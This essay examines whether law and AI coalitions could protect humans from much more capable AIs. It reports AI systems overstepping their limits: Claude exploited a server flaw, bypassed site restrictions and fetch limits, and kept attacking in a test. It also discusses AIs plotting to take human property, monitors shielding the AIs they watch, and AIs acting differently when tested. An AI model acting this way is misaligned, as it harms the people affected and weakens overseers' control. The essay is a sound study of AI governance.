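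The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people mostly follow norms because they care what others think of them, and that AIs may lack this motive. Without it, a norm binds only if somebody has the power to enforce it. AIs that did not care about humans could also agree among themselves to take what humans own. Barnett's point about successors doesn't require AIs to care about norms, because it gives them a selfish reason for restraint. But it works only if an AI expects its treatment of humans to affect how stronger AIs treat it.

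Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their old standard of living if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. He and Barnett therefore disagree more about competition for resources than about hostility. An AI could leave humans worse off by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, without any war. History supports this concern. Farmers and states took most of hunter-gatherers' land because they wanted to use it, often when the hunter-gatherers posed no threat to them.

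Barnett thinks humans could still retire comfortably, because AI would make the economy so much larger. They could live on income from land and shares without doing anything useful for an AI, but only if their property rights held. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues for relying on law that both humans and AIs accept, but someone would still have to enforce that law.

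## Who would enforce rules against a far more capable AI?

Hanson made his case for law in 2009, after a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future machines must have the right values. He thought a shared law mattered more. He argued that people who had to leave their country would look for a place where they could trade and nobody would rob them, rather than choose one by how its citizens answered a survey about values. Retirees would care less about whether anyone there wanted their skills, as long as the locals respected their property.

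Humans living among far more capable machines would be in much the same position as those retirees. They would have little work to sell, but they could live comfortably on what they owned. Hanson expected the machines to enforce the law. They would need some law to keep the peace among themselves, and if they used the same law in dealing with humans, it would also protect humans, who could not enforce it themselves.

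If capable AIs enforced rules on each other, they might not apply the same law to humans. Strong powers have often kept order among themselves while leaving others out. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming parts of the African coast, and no African ruler took part. The rules helped Europeans avoid fighting each other over Africa, but they did not protect Africans from losing their land.

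### Why the strong might protect the weak

The AI researcher Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect humans from much more powerful machines, but partly changed her mind. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whichever member is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a weak member has to face the whole group or persuade members with most of its power to join in. Any of them might report the plot, which gets harder to hide as it grows.

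Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans hold 1 per cent of all power and AIs hold the other 99. One AI wants to take what humans own, and to succeed it needs a coalition with more than half of all power. Each AI it approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If power is spread across many AIs, it has to approach more of them, so it is more likely to be reported.

| AIs and their share of power | How many others the plotter must persuade | Chance that nobody reports it |
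|---|---|---|
| 99 AIs with 1 per cent each | 50 | About 8 per cent |
| 9 AIs with 11 per cent each | 4 | About 81 per cent |
| 3 AIs with 33 per cent each | 1 | 95 per cent |
| 1 AI with 99 per cent | 0 | 100 per cent |

Humans are equally weak in every row of the table. In the first row, they are fairly safe because many AIs would have to agree to rob them. In the last row, law cannot protect them because one agent is stronger than all the others combined and doesn't need their agreement.

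Grace also thinks many AIs would refuse to join even if it were safe. Once a majority has robbed one minority and got away with it, the next robbery is easier to organise, and some of the first robbers may be its victims.

She thinks both reasons would apply to machines as well as people. But human majorities may also leave minorities alone out of compassion or conformity, which machines might lack. To separate these explanations, she considers groups that many people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She suspects that the law still gives them some protection, but says she has not looked into it extensively.

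Both reasons are weaker if the line between humans and AIs is an obvious place for protection to stop. Each AI might then expect the others to join an attack on humans, so the plotter would need to do little persuading. No AI would need to fear being next, because robbing humans would set no precedent for robbing machines. Similarly, European governments in the 1880s had little reason to think that a state that seized African land would also seize European land. Grace therefore recommends blurring the line with many different kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and trade and friendship between humans and AIs. She thinks it would be terrible to give humans and machines separate legal systems from the start. The contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would fit this advice.

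Grace's description of law closely resembles collective security, which the League of Nations failed to provide because its members would not take the risk of defending one another. Within a country, the government pays police to take that risk. AIs that only promised to defend humans might do no more than League members did for Ethiopia when Italy invaded it in 1935.

### Would the restraints on states work on an AI?

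States sometimes hold back because they expect retaliation, care about their reputation, or face opposition at home or abroad. Monitoring makes each of these pressures more effective. The table shows what each would require to restrain an AI.

| Source of restraint | What it needs | With one dominant AI | With many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The AI loses something it values if cooperation ends | Only while humans can supply or damage something that matters to it | AIs that need each other could also retaliate |
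| Reputation | Others can identify the AI and refuse to deal with it | Little effect, since it has few partners to lose | Possible, if other AIs care how it treats humans |
| Domestic opposition | Parts of the system can refuse to take part | Unlikely if its copies share its goals | Each AI can refuse to help the others |
| Outside coalition | Its members are strong enough and stay united | No | Possible, if strong AIs side with humans |
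| Monitoring | Monitors understand what they see and report it | Humans would have to do it | AIs could watch each other |

Reciprocity depends on leverage, and under Mohseni's condition humans need enough leverage to secure the share of resources they depend on. Having many AIs would help if an AI that cheated humans could lose AI partners as well as human ones. But those AI partners would have to give up profitable dealings with it for the sake of humans.

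Reputation can only constrain an actor that others can recognise. The United States will still be recognisable in twenty years, but a developer can copy, retrain or rename an AI much sooner than that. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests registering AI models and identifying individual systems, mainly so that researchers can monitor how they behave. This could also let others avoid a system with a bad record. But a register would not make other AIs care about that record. They might ignore it, just as governments seldom thought much less of each other for breaking treaties with colonised peoples.

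Rulers need soldiers, officials and often voters, who can refuse to cooperate. In Weingast's model, two groups can stop a ruler if they resist together. But thousands of copies of one AI might all cooperate with each other. People could refuse to work for the AI while it still needed them to run its power stations and data centres. Developers might also train copies to refuse unlawful requests from each other.

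The same problem could arise in human governments. If a president's soldiers and officials were AIs that obeyed every order, much of the opposition that now restrains presidents would disappear. Kolt and colleagues argue that training AIs to obey the law could make them harder to use in a coup.

No coalition could defeat an AI that was stronger than everyone else combined. If there were several strong AIs, humans would need some of them as allies and would have to stop the aggressor from making its own deal with them. Weaker European states had some influence over the United States after 1945 because it needed them against the Soviet Union. An AI with a dangerous rival might need humans in the same way, but only if humans controlled something that would help it win.

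Having many AIs would probably help most with monitoring, since an AI could check work that people could not follow. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) notes that developers have used AIs to test other AIs for several years. But he expects most AIs to be built on a few models, because the best models are so much better than the rest. AIs that look separate could therefore have the same flaws and make the same choices. Suppose the 99 AIs in the earlier example were copies of three models, and all copies of a model answered alike. The plotter would then have to persuade only one other model, and its chance of going unreported would rise from 8 to 95 per cent.

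Monitors may also protect the AIs they are supposed to watch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives protecting another model as an example of an AI acting on its own motivation against a user's instructions. Mohseni finds that monitors should come from outside the population they watch, but this is hard to apply if only AIs of the same kind can understand that population.

### When overseers cannot judge the work

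Luxembourg is far weaker than the United States, but its officials can understand an American tariff as well as American officials can. Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of government assume this roughly equal understanding between those who govern and those who are governed. He says theorists have not had to examine the assumption because it has always been true.

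Rost considers an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited public role such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Humans can override or dissolve the AI, and they must periodically renew its authority. He assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job, so his argument does not depend on a hostile AI.

He compares it with a central bank. The bank's governors publish minutes and answer legislators' questions, and politicians can eventually replace them. These checks are partly independent, so if the minutes are vague, legislators can still ask questions and see whether inflation is on target. But all of them require someone outside the bank who can judge its work. If nobody could judge the AI's work, then publishing its reasoning, questioning it and threatening to replace it would all become less useful at once.

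Suppose three checks on an AI each miss one violation in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three miss the same violation 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all miss the same violations because humans cannot understand them, 20 per cent go undetected, and a fourth check of the same kind would not help.

Rost separates AI reasoning that people cannot yet inspect from reasoning that no person could follow even with full access. Better research tools might solve the first problem but not the second. Still, people often judge work they could not have done themselves. A patient can tell whether an operation relieved the pain, and a simple computer program can check a formal proof that no mathematician understands. Rost accepts that humans could judge some of an AI's work by its results, and suggests limiting an AI whose reasoning they cannot follow to that kind of work.

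Judging many public decisions requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which researchers already struggle to work out for treaties. Rost adds that a very capable AI could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it.

Rost's result could be seen as built in, since he takes his tests from democratic theory and applies them to an AI that by definition exceeds human understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so not everything fails them. This is a reasonable defence of the tests, but the conclusion still depends heavily on how much of the AI's work humans would be unable to judge.

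He examines only a single AI, and says that several AIs with different objectives might check each other. They could match each other's understanding, which humans would be unable to do. Humans would then rely on some AIs to report and restrain others, so Grace's coalition would need to include those AIs.

### Could developers build in obedience?

Companies can try to train AIs to obey the law, whereas nobody designed Russia or the United States to keep treaties. Kolt and colleagues call this legal alignment. An AI could follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same task, whether or not those rules legally apply to AIs. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed "law-following AI", which could also involve changing the law to impose duties on AIs themselves.

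In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) compares law to a coach as well as an umpire. A legally aligned AI booking a hotel room for a customer would not blackmail the owner for a lower price, even if the customer did not mind. It could also learn from the law on agents and their clients not to choose a worse hotel to earn its developer a higher commission.

Kolt doubts that punishment would be enough to make a superhuman AI obey. Humans might be unable to disable it, and its motives might differ so much from theirs that penalties would not deter it. Developers may also be reluctant to build in penalties that could cost them business. He therefore turns to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a well-functioning legal system use its rules as standards for their own conduct instead of just calculating the risk of punishment. An AI with this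 attitude would follow a rule even if *p*, the extra loss from breaking it, were zero.

This would solve the enforcement problem, but it would do so by giving the AI the right motives. Rost reaches a similar conclusion about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. An AI that could resist correction will accept it only if it values doing so or faces technical barriers it cannot get around, however capable it is. Nobody has demonstrated such barriers for an AI that capable, and Rost calls the first option "the alignment problem restated". He leaves open whether an AI might come to accept correction through its own reasoning, for example because it valued human trust.

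Teaching an AI to respect law is therefore a form of alignment, but it may be an easier one. Law is written down in great detail, and courts have applied it to many real disputes. It also gives developers a standard they did not write themselves. Grace points out that outsiders can much more easily check whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks than whether its decision about breaks was the best one under some agreed set of values. She thinks rules will matter more than values if AI improves gradually and no single system overtakes human society for a long time. She agrees that an AI's values would matter most if it quickly took control of everything.

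Law would also leave gaps. Kolt and colleagues describe it as a minimum standard for safe behaviour, since many harmful acts are legal. An AI could follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, or exploit loopholes no human had noticed. Kolt adds that huge numbers of AIs could make individually harmless decisions that are destructive in combination.

Researchers have begun testing whether AIs engage in insider trading, deceptive marketing or copyright violations. Kolt reports that telling an AI to obey the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. But AIs often recognise tests and behave differently in them, and a superhuman AI might avoid obvious violations while committing others that people could not detect. A good test result would then show little about its behaviour elsewhere.

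Current AI models do not reliably respect the limits placed on them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. US government agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

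In September, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents involving cybersecurity exercises. In one follow-up test, its researchers edited the record of an incident to include stronger signs that the situation was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking even though it recognised that its attacks were more likely to do actual damage. But in the original incidents, Claude kept to its assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide the evidence.

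These incidents show that training has not yet made Claude respect every limit, and that its developer could still discover what it had done and remove its access. Because the incidents were selected, they do not show how often Claude ignores restrictions. Not every restriction on a website is a law, either. The incidents also do not show how a system that people could neither understand nor disconnect would behave.

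### AIs that make the law

Kolt expects AIs to have several legal roles. They are already subjects of law in practice, because their actions can comply with or violate legal rules even though they are not legal persons. They could use the law by making contracts and, perhaps through human representatives, going to court. They could also write and enforce law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law that ChatGPT wrote, and some American judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

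Legal alignment becomes circular if AIs help make the laws they are trained to obey. Kolt gives the example of an AI that writes weaker rules on cryptocurrency so that AIs can trade online more freely. It could then obey the law perfectly while doing what stronger rules would have prevented. Powerful states did something similar when they wrote a veto for themselves into the rules of the Security Council. Anthropic has already credited several Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour, although humans invited them to help.

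Kolt also worries that legal rights could strengthen AIs' influence over lawmaking, since companies have used their legal status to shape laws in their favour. And AIs could produce new rules so quickly, or with such complicated reasoning, that people would no longer know what the law required.

Developers also have to decide which country's law an AI should follow. An AI trained to obey American law might help the United States break a treaty that American courts will not enforce. Kolt and colleagues suggest that international human rights might provide a standard where domestic law is unjust. An AI that followed that standard could refuse orders that its government considered lawful, and the government might then prefer a different AI.

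To deal with the circularity, Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the role of AIs in lawmaking and keeping consequential legal decisions with humans. A legislature could require a human vote on every law, for instance, but that would be a weak safeguard if the legislators needed an AI to tell them what each law would do.
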